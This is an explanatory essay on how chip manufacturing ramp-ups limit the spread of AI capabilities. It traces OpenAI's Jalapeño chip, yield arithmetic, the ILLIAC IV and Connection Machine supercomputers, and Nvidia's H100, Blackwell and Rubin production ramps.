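# Manufacturing ramp-up as a limit on how fast AI capabilities spread

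## How AI chips are made and what a ramp-up is

Companies use large numbers of specialised computer chips to train modern artificial intelligence (AI) models and for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Most of these chips are either graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games, or processors designed for AI from the outset, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Designers regularly find ways to get more computing out of a given amount of silicon or electricity, but a design is only a set of files that a manufacturer still has to turn into working chips. The ramp-up is the period in which output rises from the first few chips to volume production, when an established production line makes them in large numbers.

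The time a chip spends in factories partly determines how soon a far better design would change what AI can do, and for how many people. That time is fairly well known, but the other factors are harder to estimate.

One current example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first AI chip, which the company built for inference. OpenAI and outside analysts have published dates for it, and these sometimes differ.

### From design to first silicon

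Engineers first decide what computing units, memory and connections a chip will have, then turn that plan into a layout of billions of transistors. They test the layout extensively in simulation, because a mistake that reaches the factory delays the chip by months. Designing such a chip from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Teams are under heavy pressure to go faster, and *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes a push to cut the checking stage from years to months.

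OpenAI (2026) says its Jalapeño chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory. The company credits its own AI models with part of that speed. Another reason, according to Tom's Hardware, is that OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), published by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI was hiring the team. Both figures could be right if OpenAI counts from later in the project.

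Tape-out is closer to the middle of the work than the end. The factory, or fab, must then make a set of masks, the patterned plates that it uses to print each layer of the circuit. Next it runs the first wafers, which are silicon discs, usually 300 mm across, on which it makes many chips at once. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars and the time at about six months, unless the customer pays to speed it up. If the first chips fail, the engineers have to find the fault and tape out again.

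Jalapeño fits the six-month figure well. Shan and colleagues date its tape-out to November 2025, and in late August 2026 they wrote that the team had worked with actual silicon for only three months, so the first chips must have arrived around May, about six months after tape-out. Those chips evidently worked, since by late June OpenAI had samples running AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. Even so, a revised version with roughly 25% better performance per watt was already in the fab by August.

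### Through the fab and the packaging line

Once the design is sound, every chip after that goes through the same manufacturing steps. In testimony to the US Senate, Isaacs (2025) divides these into a front end, where fabs print circuits onto wafers, and a back end, where the chips are assembled, tested and packaged.

In the front end, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away the exposed material, add new material, and repeat this for each layer, in hundreds of steps overall. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's 3-nanometre process to need 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer. It estimated that a blank wafer takes about three months to finish on TSMC's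 older 5-nanometre process, and longer on the 3-nanometre one.

Those months delay output but don't limit its volume. A fab works on thousands of wafers at once, so if it has room, an order ten times as large does not take ten times as long. Fabs often don't have room. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes a market in which they cannot make enough logic and memory chips for the companies that want to deploy them. When a fab is full, a new design has to displace another product on the production line.

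When a wafer is finished, a tester touches each die (one chip's worth of silicon) with fine probes and records which ones work. The factory cuts up the wafer, discards the failed dies and sends the good ones to packaging. An ordinary chip needs little more than a protective case with electrical contacts, but an AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single unit, close enough together for data to move between them very quickly. TSMC's method for this is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The memory comes from other companies' fabs, and packaging can't begin until the buyer has secured it, even if the processors are finished.

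The research group Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies (the processor part) are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. It treats both figures as uncertain ranges in its calculations. Sixteen weeks looks a little short if it covers everything from the blank wafer onwards, at least for the newest processes, because three months in the fab and eight weeks in packaging already add up to about 21 weeks. Other industry figures are consistent with a longer time. The ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives 4 to 8 weeks for final assembly and test, and anything from 12 weeks to more than six months for the whole manufacturing process. An article by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, reprinted by EMSNow, gives up to 26 weeks from order to delivery. Four to six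 months is a fair summary for a chip with a working design and a secure place in the production queue.

A new manufacturing process takes longer to introduce than a new chip on an old process. Before full production, a fab goes through risk production, making wafers while still getting the process under control. SemiAnalysis notes that this generally starts a year before high-volume manufacturing. A chip designer who uses a process that is already running avoids most of that wait, which is one reason it would help if existing fabs could make the better design in the opening question.

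### From chip to data centre

A packaged chip cannot do anything useful by itself. Manufacturers mount it on a circuit board, put the boards into servers and the servers into racks, and connect the racks with fast networks. For Jalapeño, the electronics manufacturer Celestica provides the boards and racks. Figures for how long this stage takes are harder to find, because the time depends heavily on the size of the system and on whether a building with enough electricity is ready. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, reports that the drug company Eli Lilly's system of more than 1,000 GPUs took four months to assemble. NVIDIA presents this as fast, and the system is small by AI developers' standards. Power can take even longer, because connections to the electricity grid repeatedly lag behind both the hardware and the buildings, according to Shan and colleagues.

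Software also takes time. In August 2026, when OpenAI already had working chips, its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) listed what remained before deployment: production qualification (showing that the chip is fit to manufacture and use in quantity), more mature software, preparation for operating at scale, and tests on more models. Each new family of AI models needs its own low-level code on a new chip. OpenAI's engineers used AI to write much of that code, and within two months they achieved high performance on three openly available models that had not been in the chip's original production plan. Much of this work can be done while the wafers are still in the fab, so it doesn't have to delay deployment by the full time it takes.

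### Yield

Fabs do not get every die right. Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work, and it decides how many chips a given number of wafers will produce. The simplest model of it assumes that tiny defects land on the wafer at random, independently of one another, and that a single defect ruins a die. If *A* is the area of a die and *D* the average number of defects per unit of area, a die will have *A* × *D* defects on average. The number on any particular die then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events, and the probability of having none at all is

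yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)

A die of 8 square centimetres is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, such a die has 0.8 defects on average, and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so about 45% of the dies work. At the same defect density, a die of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of about 90%. Defects therefore ruin a much larger share of big dies than of small ones, and AI chips tend to be big. Jalapeño's main die is about as large as a single exposure allows.

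The formula also shows why output can climb steeply during a ramp-up without new machines. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 65 whole dies of 8 square centimetres, after losses at the round edge. About 13 of them would work at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 29 at 0.1, and 43 at 0.05. If engineers can find the sources of defects and cut the density to a quarter, the fab makes more than three times as many good chips from the same number of wafers.

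Real yields can be higher or lower than this model predicts. Defects tend to cluster on some dies and leave their neighbours clean, so the true yield is higher than the formula predicts for the same average defect density. Designers also include spare parts so that a die with a defect can still be sold. Jalapeño has some of this redundancy, and wafer-scale chips depend on it entirely. But the formula leaves out systematic faults, such as a pattern that the process always prints badly, which are common early on and lower the yield. Packaging also has its own yield, and its failures are expensive because a spoiled package usually wastes a good processor and several good memory stacks.

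### Four dates

One person may say that a chip took nine months and another that the same chip took three years, because they are measuring between different dates. Distinguishing four dates avoids most of this confusion, for a 1970s supercomputer as well as for a GPU.

| Date | What counts | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Project start | An organisation puts people to work on the design | Mid-2024, or about February 2025 on OpenAI's nine-month count |
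| First working machine | A complete unit runs real programs | May or June 2026, in the laboratory |
| First delivery to a user | Someone starts to use a unit for its intended work | Planned for the end of 2026, in OpenAI's own data centres |
| Volume production | A standing line makes the product in large numbers, with the number stated | Gradual increase over 2027, most of the output late in the year |

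The entries for volume production come from Shan and colleagues and are a schedule that may slip. It seems to have slipped already, since an earlier Reuters report, relayed by Capital Brief, put mass production in 2026. If the current schedule holds, Jalapeño will take about two years to get from tape-out to the bulk of its output, and more than three years from the first hiring. The nine months that OpenAI advertises cover only an early part of that time.

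An established producer can be quicker. Nvidia's Rubin, a GPU that competes with Jalapeño, reached packaging tape-out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño did. Shan and colleagues found that the first Rubin systems started shipping to customers in August 2026, ten months after tape-out. Nvidia releases new AI chips every year and already has the suppliers, server designs and customers that a newcomer must find, which probably explains much of the gap.

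The term "volume production" needs a number beside it, because a large run has meant sixty machines for some supercomputers and means millions of units for a successful GPU. In early December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* gave a hint of Jalapeño's scale when it reported negotiations over a data centre for about 300 megawatts of the chips. At the chip's rated 700 watts, that is enough power for about 430,000 of them, or considerably fewer once networks, cooling and other equipment are included.

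### What AI can do and how many people can use it

Much of the interest in ramp-ups comes from a debate about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI might go from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures this as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate 100% of them.

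In that definition, Davidson is measuring capability, the level of the best AI systems, so a task counts as soon as AI could readily take it over, whether or not any employer has made the change. Deployment is a separate measure of how many people and firms use a system and how much work they get out of it. A very capable system that only a few thousand people can use would count fully towards takeoff in Davidson's sense but would barely affect most people's lives.

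Manufacturing may limit capability and deployment differently. As an invented example, suppose that the world has 10 million AI chips in service, that a new chip does the work of five old ones, and that the factory makes 20,000 new chips in its first year. Together they equal 100,000 old chips, or 1% of installed compute (the total computing power of all AI chips in service), which adds very little for the general public. But if one developer buys all 20,000, it might have enough compute to train a better model than anyone else has. The early part of a ramp-up could therefore matter a good deal for capability, while deployment depends more on the later part.

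The division is imprecise because developers also run models to do research and produce training data. Still, OpenAI says that "inference is where AI reaches people," and a chip like Jalapeño mostly affects deployment.

Designing a new chip is also only one way to give AI more computing power. Developers can write better software for the chips they already have, including algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Computing power adjusted for such gains is called effective compute, and increasing it through software requires no new chips. Chip designers can also develop better chips for existing fabs, which means going through the steps from tape-out onwards. Or chipmakers can build more fabs to produce more wafers. Construction takes 18 to 24 months on average, according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), and must finish before the first wafer can start its own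 months of processing.

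## Parallel supercomputers, 1966 to 1994

When OpenAI finished its Jalapeño design, it could send the files to TSMC's existing fabs, but the builders of the first parallel computers often had to develop the chips, packages and memory along with the machine. A parallel computer splits a problem among many processors that work at the same time, while most computers of the period had one processor that carried out instructions one at a time. AI chips also rely on parallel processing, so the early parallel machines are a natural case for studying how long a new kind of computing hardware takes to spread.

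Historians have covered two parallel supercomputers in detail. The University of Illinois began ILLIAC IV in 1966, and the company Thinking Machines sold the Connection Machine from 1986. Neither came near mass production. There was only ever one ILLIAC IV, and Thinking Machines sold perhaps 150 computers in eight years. Their histories are weak evidence of how long it takes to increase production from a hundred units to a million, but better evidence of why some designs never get that far.

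### ILLIAC IV

Daniel Slotnick, a computer scientist who had worked on parallel machines at the electrical company Westinghouse, moved to the University of Illinois in 1965. The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, agreed to pay for a much larger parallel machine. Slotnick planned four quadrants of 64 processors each. A control unit in each quadrant would send one instruction to all 64 processors, and each would apply it to its own data. The goal was a billion operations per second. In February 1966 the university's trustees signed a contract with an estimated cost of just over $8 million, according to *The ILLIAC IV* (Hord, 1982). The computer maker Burroughs won the job of building the hardware, and Texas Instruments was to supply the processors.

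The logic circuits failed first. Slotnick's team wanted very fast circuits with 20 logic gates in each package, and Texas Instruments tried to make them by mounting four chips on a shared base and wiring them together. It could not make the layered bases precisely enough, and signals leaked between neighbouring wires. *The History of Parallel Processing at Burroughs* (1981), by the Burroughs engineers Stokes and Cantarella, gives low production yield as the published reason for ending the work. Stokes and Cantarella blame the multichip design, because a package could not be tested until it was complete, when it was too late to repair. If each chip had an 80% chance of working, only about 41% of four-chip packages would work (0.8⁴). Modern factories avoid much of this loss by testing every chip before they package it.

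Texas Instruments asked for another year. The ILLIAC IV team instead switched to simpler packages with seven gates each, and had to redo the circuit boards and wiring. Slotnick put the loss at more than a year and $4 million, in a memoir quoted by Gilliam, who writes histories of research organisations. Texas Instruments solved the problem within about a year anyway, and began selling circuits much like the ones the team had needed.

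The smaller packages held seven gates instead of 20, so the machine needed nearly three times as many, and they took up the space Burroughs had reserved for its thin-film memory, which stored data in a thin magnetic layer. Larger processor units would have needed longer wires, and signals would have arrived too late. Accounts differ on whether the memory worked. Hord describes prototypes that were running after two years and about $1 million, but no longer fitted. Slotnick wrote that Burroughs could not make a workable version for the changing design, which added another year and $2 million. Stokes and Cantarella recall that Burroughs gave up thin film as a product because older magnetic memory remained competitive and semiconductor memory was improving quickly. All three accounts could be true, though each party had a reason to place the blame elsewhere.

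Slotnick gave the contract for the replacement memory to Fairchild Semiconductor, which had only an empty room for the project at the time. Within a few months Fairchild had made about 33,000 memory chips of 256 bits each, almost exactly as many as 64 processors needed, and it delivered them on schedule. So even around 1970, a supplier with a sound process could go from nothing to tens of thousands of new chips in less than a year.

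Burroughs shipped the computer in April 1972, before it worked properly. It went to NASA's Ames Research Center in California because protests against military research had made the Illinois campus seem unsafe for it. By the summer of 1973 it was running at reduced speed and occasionally producing correct results. In June 1975 engineers began a four-month overhaul. They found thousands of manufacturing faults in circuit boards and connectors, and replaced 110,000 unreliable resistors. Reliable service began that November, nearly ten years after the contract.

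By 1972 a single quadrant had cost $31 million. Hord compares this with the original price of $8 million for all four, which means DARPA got a quarter of the machine for nearly four times the price. That comparison may be too harsh, because Chen (1967) reported in an internal IBM memo, *A Description of the ILLIAC IV*, that Burroughs and Texas Instruments had committed themselves to one quadrant, for $7.6 million and delivery in 1969, and that the full machine would cost $14 million to $15 million. Chen worked for a competitor and relied partly on information from friends, but wrote before there were any overruns to explain. On Chen's figures, the quadrant cost about four times its price and arrived three years late, and the two component failures account for about two of those years. The Computer History Museum gives a higher total of $40 million, and Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*,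 a history of DARPA's 1980s computing programme, reports that software eventually doubled the $31 million.

Sources also disagree about the machine's speed. Roland gives about 50 million floating-point operations per second (calculations on numbers in scientific notation), a twentieth of the goal. Hord gives 200 to 300 million instructions per second. The cuts to the hardware can explain Hord's range. With a quarter of the planned processors running at about half the planned clock speed, the machine would manage roughly 130 million operations per second, or twice that on shorter numbers, which each processor could handle in pairs. Roland's figure may be closer to what users got from real programs.

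The delay caused by the lack of software is harder to estimate. The university's first programming language for the machine, TRANQUIL, gave disappointing results and the developers dropped it. NASA's users later wrote their own language for fluid-flow problems. Even after 1975 ILLIAC IV had almost no operating system, so users took turns running their programs on the whole machine. But better software could not have made reliable use possible much earlier, because users first needed hardware that gave correct answers. Once the hardware did, ILLIAC IV was the fastest computer in the world for certain problems, and NASA kept it until 1981.

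Manufacturing trouble delayed the only ILLIAC IV, but it doesn't explain why nobody built more. In 1972 Burroughs studied whether it could repackage the machine as a product, and the likely customers it surveyed wanted something more refined and easier to program. The company designed a new parallel computer for them, the Burroughs Scientific Processor, which ran programs in FORTRAN, the standard language of scientific computing. Burroughs built prototype and production models. According to Stokes and Cantarella, these met most of their design goals, but the product still failed commercially. Both were Burroughs engineers, so they had a reason to defend the hardware but little reason to invent a commercial failure.

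DARPA's managers drew different lessons from ILLIAC IV. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office in the early 1980s, thought the project had succeeded because it showed that such a machine could work and brought several new components into use. Lawrence Roberts, who had run the office earlier, came to think the designers should have used older and slower circuits. Stephen Squires, who joined in 1983 and soon took charge of computer architecture, called the project a "pure frontal assault" because almost every part of the machine was new, and a fault in any part could delay the rest. He wanted each new project to use as few untried technologies as possible, preferably one.

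### The Connection Machine

The Connection Machine was the best-known product of that policy. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted a computer for AI research with tens of thousands of very simple processors working together a little like brain cells. In May 1983 Hillis and Sheryl Handler, who had helped start a genetic engineering firm, founded Thinking Machines. They raised $16 million from private investors. In early 1984 DARPA added $3 million for a prototype with about 16,000 processors, and an option worth $1.65 million for one with about 65,000.

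The overall design was new, but Thinking Machines deliberately used mostly ordinary parts. Each processor handled one bit at a time, and 16 of them fitted on a custom chip that was slow by the standards of the day. The chips gave off so little heat that air could cool them. Hillis wrote that factories could make them "by methods similar to those for making personal computers and pocket calculators." A full machine needed 4,096 of these chips, and the company put a computer at the factory in California to test them there. Thinking Machines finished the smaller prototype on 15 May 1985, six weeks early, and the full one by the end of the year. The first commercial model, the CM-1, went on sale in the spring of 1986, three years after the company began.

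The chip industry deserves some of the credit, as it had improved a great deal since 1966. But other projects in the same DARPA programme suggest that Squires had a point. The engineering firm BBN planned a machine called Monarch with custom processors and switching chips and a new kind of packaging. It would eventually have needed circuit features finer than DARPA's chip-making service could deliver, and Roland counts it among the disappointments. BBN's earlier Butterfly used Motorola microprocessors that anyone could buy. BBN began expanding it from ten processors to 128 in October 1983, installed the first large one in February 1985, and had 19 Butterflies of various sizes in use by March 1986. However, the Butterfly had a head start, because DARPA had supported its design since 1977.

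Sources disagree about how many CM-1s the company sold. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) gives seven. Roland gives a dozen by the summer of 1987, and says DARPA bought about half of them. *'Electronic Brain' Worthy of Name* (Garfinkel, 1990), a newspaper report from the time, also gives a dozen. The higher number is more likely, because the report is close to the events and Roland's later history agrees with it. Either way the production run was tiny, and even 12 full-sized machines would have needed only about 49,000 processor chips.

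The CM-1 sold poorly because few people could use it. It could not run FORTRAN and had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which most scientific programs need. It suited AI researchers, but few of their laboratories could afford a $5 million computer. DARPA was partly responsible because it had ruled out floating-point hardware, both to keep the first machines simple and to avoid alarming established supercomputer makers such as Cray. The decision did keep the CM-1 on schedule. Howard Resnikov, a research director who had argued for a more flexible design, thought the company had lost three years in the market by aiming at AI.

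The CM-2 had both FORTRAN and floating-point hardware. Taubes and Gilliam date its announcement to April 1986, but Garfinkel and *Thinking Machines Corporation*, a history from an MIT course, date it to April 1987. *Thinking Machines Corporation* places the commercial launch of the CM-1 in April 1986, so Taubes may have confused the two launches. The later date also fits better with Roland's account, in which the CM-2 came out by the summer of 1987. If 1987 is right, the company needed about a year to replace the CM-1, which scientists could barely use, with a machine they could use.

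Sales then rose quickly, as the running totals show. The figure for late 1989 comes from the trade publication Tech Monitor.

| Date | Connection Machines sold so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1987 | 12 | Roland |
| End of 1988 | 20 | Garfinkel |
| Late 1989 | About 40 | Tech Monitor |
| February 1990 | More than 50 | Garfinkel |
| 1994 | 150, or 125 in another count | Roland; Gilliam |

In the 14 months from the end of 1988 to February 1990, the company delivered about 30 machines, more than in its first three years of sales. Output could evidently rise with orders, so the low totals were probably not due to limited factory capacity. From 1990 to 1994, sales averaged between 19 and 25 machines a year.

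### DARPA's purchases and the size of the market

Few organisations bought supercomputers. In 1983 the United States had about sixty, and Cray, the leading maker, had installed 46 machines there. Supercomputers cost several million dollars each, so even a very successful design would sell in the tens or low hundreds. IBM didn't try to sell the RP3, an experimental parallel computer it had developed with DARPA's support. It also refused to make extra copies for other researchers, and DARPA eventually ended the funding.

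In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that DARPA, which had paid for Thinking Machines' prototype, had also subsidised the sale of some 24 Connection Machines, sometimes paying the entire price. Taubes puts the total at $55 million, a fifth of the company's revenue up to then. The subsidy mattered most at the start, when DARPA was buying about half of the CM-1s. Later, most of the revenue came from outside the subsidy, although some of that was also public money, including DARPA research contracts. By Gilliam's count, only about a tenth of the machines went to commercial buyers. American Express bought two, and Dow Jones used one to search news articles. Many companies found the machines too hard to program and too prone to breakdowns.

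Competitors complained that the subsidies were unfair. Henry Burkhardt, the founder of the supercomputer company Kendall Square Research, told reporters that firms with government money had "no interest in solving customers' problems." Burkhardt had a stake in the dispute, but Thinking Machines did put off serving businesses. When its managers discussed a group for business customers, Hillis and Handler were reluctant, and the idea stalled for some time. The administration of President George H. W. Bush ended the special treatment after the newspaper story. In 1992 Thinking Machines lost $17 million. The loss of DARPA's help was not the only cause, because the company's newest computer was also in trouble.

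Thinking Machines had several rivals that sold parallel computers, including Kendall Square Research, nCUBE and MasPar, whose computer was similar to the CM-2. According to Taubes, these three companies and Intel were starting to ship faster supercomputers than those of Thinking Machines by the end of 1991. Unit sales for the three smaller companies are hard to find. Their machines show that several firms could build such computers, but provide little evidence of how quickly any of them could have raised output.

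### Why standard microprocessors won

By the late 1980s several companies were building supercomputers more cheaply. They linked a smaller number of the microprocessors that factories already made for personal computers and workstations, instead of tens of thousands of simple custom processors. Most of Intel's parallel machines had only about 32 processors, but each processor was many times faster than one in the Connection Machine.

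One advantage of mass-produced processors was cost. Designing a processor costs about the same whether the factory makes a thousand or ten million, so the design cost per chip falls as the run grows. A $10 million design would add about $200 to the cost of each chip if spread over the 49,000 chips in a dozen full-sized CM-1s, but only $1 if spread over ten million desktop computers. Desktop sales also bring in more money for the next design than a maker of a dozen supercomputers a year can match.

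Custom chips also lose some of their speed advantage during development, because engineers have to settle the design early and standard chips keep improving while the rest of the machine is built. If standard chips double in speed every 18 months, they become four times as fast during a three-year project like the CM-1. A custom chip therefore has to start with a lead of more than four times to be ahead when it goes on sale, and its maker then has to start again. *Connection Machine*, a technical summary from 1996, says that Thinking Machines gave up custom processors because commercial microprocessors were gaining speed much faster than custom hardware could.

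Standard processors could also run programs that customers already had. Hillis disputed this advantage in 1990, when Intel's spokesman argued that ordinary microprocessors would keep getting cheaper and faster. Hillis replied that a program for 100 processors was very different from one for 10,000, so customers who started with a few processors would have to rewrite their programs as their machines grew. Those who started with a very large number, he said, could keep the same programs and wait for faster processors. Hillis was right that parallel programs were expensive to write, but for most customers that was a reason not to start with 65,000 processors. According to Dave Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, many early buyers of the CM-2 ignored its custom single-bit processors and did most of their work on its floating-point chips, which came from an outside supplier.

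In November 1989 DARPA awarded Thinking Machines $12 million towards a computer capable of a trillion operations per second, with a scaled-down version due in 1992. The company argued for 18 months before it switched to standard microprocessors for this machine, the CM-5, which it announced in the autumn of 1991. The chips it had chosen weren't ready, so it shipped some machines with an older, slower generation, and at the time of the announcement the CM-5 was slower than the CM-2. This manufacturing delay arose at a supplier, whose schedule Thinking Machines did not control, and it added to the 18 months that the company had lost to its own indecision.

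The problem was temporary, and by 1993 a CM-5 ranked as the fastest computer in the world. But the company had high costs, including $6 million a year in rent, and could not find a partner willing to take on its debts. It filed for bankruptcy in August 1994 and later re-emerged as a small software firm that sold programs for its former competitors' parallel computers.

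## GPUs: from graphics cards to AI

Thinking Machines lost to ordinary microprocessors partly because desktop buyers were already paying for those chips to be designed and made by the million. GPUs had the same advantage. They are parallel processors, as the Connection Machine was, but video games had put them into mass production years before many AI researchers wanted them. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a computer repeats the same short calculation for millions of pixels, so a graphics chip has many small arithmetic units working side by side. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, also mostly repeat simple arithmetic on large tables of numbers.

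For about 15 years, AI researchers used graphics chips that factories were already making in bulk, and manufacturing hardly delayed them. Since 2022, Nvidia has sold AI developers a far more complicated product and replaced it every year or two, and manufacturing has mattered much more.

### From games to neural networks

The first graphics chips could only carry out a fixed set of drawing operations. In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce 3 let game developers write short programs for light and colour. Scientists soon tried to use such chips for other work, but they had to set up each problem as a picture, with numbers stored as colours. Ian Buck, a graduate student at Stanford, helped write a programming language that handled this conversion for them, then joined Nvidia and worked on the language's successor, CUDA. CUDA let people program a GPU in an extended version of the common programming language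 C. Nvidia announced it in November 2006, together with a gaming card that could run it, and released the first full version in mid-2007.

Nvidia then put CUDA into all its new GPUs, including the cheap ones, so gamers bought the hardware even if they used it only for games. By about 2009 the company counted more than 100 million CUDA-capable GPUs, compared with the perhaps 150 computers that Thinking Machines had sold.

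Few AI researchers took advantage of this at first. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford trained one kind of neural network up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary dual-core processor, but neural networks were out of fashion. Opinion changed in 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network now called AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it for five or six days on two gaming cards, a model on sale since late 2010.

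Manufacturing explains almost none of the five-year gap between CUDA and AlexNet. Researchers had to write the software, and they needed training data. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train AlexNet, only appeared in 2009. Researchers also had to be persuaded that large neural networks were worth pursuing.

Nvidia took nearly five more years to sell a GPU with units built for neural networks. It announced the V100 in May 2017, with "tensor cores" that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, and customers had systems within months. Nvidia probably spent most of those five years recognising the demand and designing the chip. AI developers could buy earlier GPUs in the meantime, so the months of manufacturing delayed them very little.

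Nvidia's sales to data centres first passed its gaming sales in the quarter to July 2020, at $1.75 billion against $1.65 billion. The data-centre figure slightly overstates demand for AI, because it included more than $500 million from Mellanox, a networking company Nvidia had just bought. Data-centre sales first exceeded gaming sales over a full financial year in the year to January 2023, at $15.0 billion against about $9 billion. For most of this period, demand limited Nvidia's sales more than supply did. The main exception was the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which affected gamers most.

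This is encouraging for a new use of an existing chip, but less so for a new chip. The factories, suppliers and production experience already existed because gamers had been paying for them since the 1990s. If nobody buys the hardware for another purpose, its manufacturers have to build all of that up themselves.

### H100: the wait for orders, then for packaging

In March 2022, Nvidia announced the H100, the GPU that many developers used to train the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates chip sales, dates the first shipments to October 2022 at the latest. By January 2023, the H100 was bringing in much more revenue than the A100, its 2020 predecessor.

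Yet Nvidia's filings show little growth over those months. Data-centre revenue was $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023 and $4.3 billion in the next. It then rose to $10.3 billion in the quarter to July, $14.5 billion in the quarter to October and $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024. So Nvidia had switched from one product to another within about two quarters, at roughly constant volume, and the big increase came later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the rush for GPUs followed over the winter. If Nvidia placed its extra orders early in 2023, the July increase fits the four to six months it takes to produce a chip with a working design.

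Supply then failed to keep up with demand. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on CoWoS packaging, the step that joins GPU dies to their memory, and expected it to last about a year and a half. TSMC could make enough H100 dies but could not package enough of them.

Unit sales are less certain than revenue. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Nvidia sold 500,000 H100s in the quarter to October 2023. This is probably too high. Networking equipment made up around 18% of data-centre revenue that financial year, and Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 that year at about $31,000. Those figures imply sales of fewer than 400,000 GPUs in the quarter, including the versions made for China. Lifetime sales are more certain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November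 2026, said that the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million.

### Blackwell: the mask, the package and the rack

Press reports said the next generation, Blackwell, was delayed by about three months, although it should have been easier to make. Orders were already waiting, and Epoch AI notes that TSMC made it on a close relative of the H100's process, so the fab did not have to master an entirely new one. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, but the early chips had a low yield. In August the company said that it had changed a mask to raise the yield and would begin the production ramp in the quarter ending in January 2025. Huang later said that the chip worked but a design flaw had made the yield too low, and that Nvidia was to blame.

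The flaw seems to have involved the package as much as the die. Each Blackwell GPU consists of two dies, both about as large as a lithography machine can print, that have to work as one chip. TSMC connected them with small silicon bridges set into the layer underneath. This was a newer version of CoWoS, which TSMC had not yet used in such volume. The materials expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package and break connections. According to industry analysts at the time, Nvidia had to redesign the upper metal layers of the die to cope with this, which meant making new masks and fabricating the dies again.

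Customers had mostly bought H100s in servers of eight, but Nvidia's main Blackwell product, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 GPUs in a liquid-cooled rack that has about 5,000 copper cables and uses around 120 kilowatts. During late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia's suppliers struggled with overheating, leaks and bad connections in these racks.

Such a rack has the same weakness as the four-chip packages for ILLIAC IV, on a larger scale. If each of the 72 GPUs, with its cables and cooling, has a 99% chance of working at first, the chance that all 72 work is about 48%. At 99.9% it is 93%. But technicians can open a rack and replace the bad part, so failures lead to weeks of testing more often than to scrapped hardware, and output can rise quickly once assemblers know what to look for.

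Nvidia shipped 13,000 samples of its Blackwell GPUs in the quarter to October 2024. In the next quarter, Blackwell brought in $11 billion, or about 300,000 GPUs at the middle of Epoch AI's price range. In the quarter to April 2025, it accounted for nearly 70% of Nvidia's $34 billion in computing revenue, or about 640,000 GPUs at the same price.

Nvidia was more optimistic about that spring, saying, according to DIGITIMES, that major hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) were deploying an average of nearly 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a week. Over 13 weeks that would be about 940,000 GPUs, well above what the revenue could account for, even if the figure covered all the hyperscalers together. It may describe the best weeks at the end of the quarter.

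By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by its own count, or about 2.5 million according to Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI has not fully reconciled the two figures. By either count, Blackwell shipments came close in about a year to the total Hopper took three years to reach. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, according to Epoch AI data cited in Duprey's *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (2026). A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s on paper, so that is roughly 1.2 million actual GPUs. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though it is most confident in those for Nvidia.

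### Rubin: a fast ramp after a slow year

The latest generation is Rubin, which Nvidia sells with its Vera processor as Vera Rubin. All six of the platform's chips were in the fab by August 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The first systems shipped about a year later, even though Nvidia had years of practice and more orders than it could fill.

Readers of Nvidia's announcements could have missed the ramp-up. Huang said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production. At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) described it as "ramping into full production", and in August, at about the time the first systems shipped to customers, as "now in full production". "Full production" evidently covers everything from the first production wafers to finished racks.

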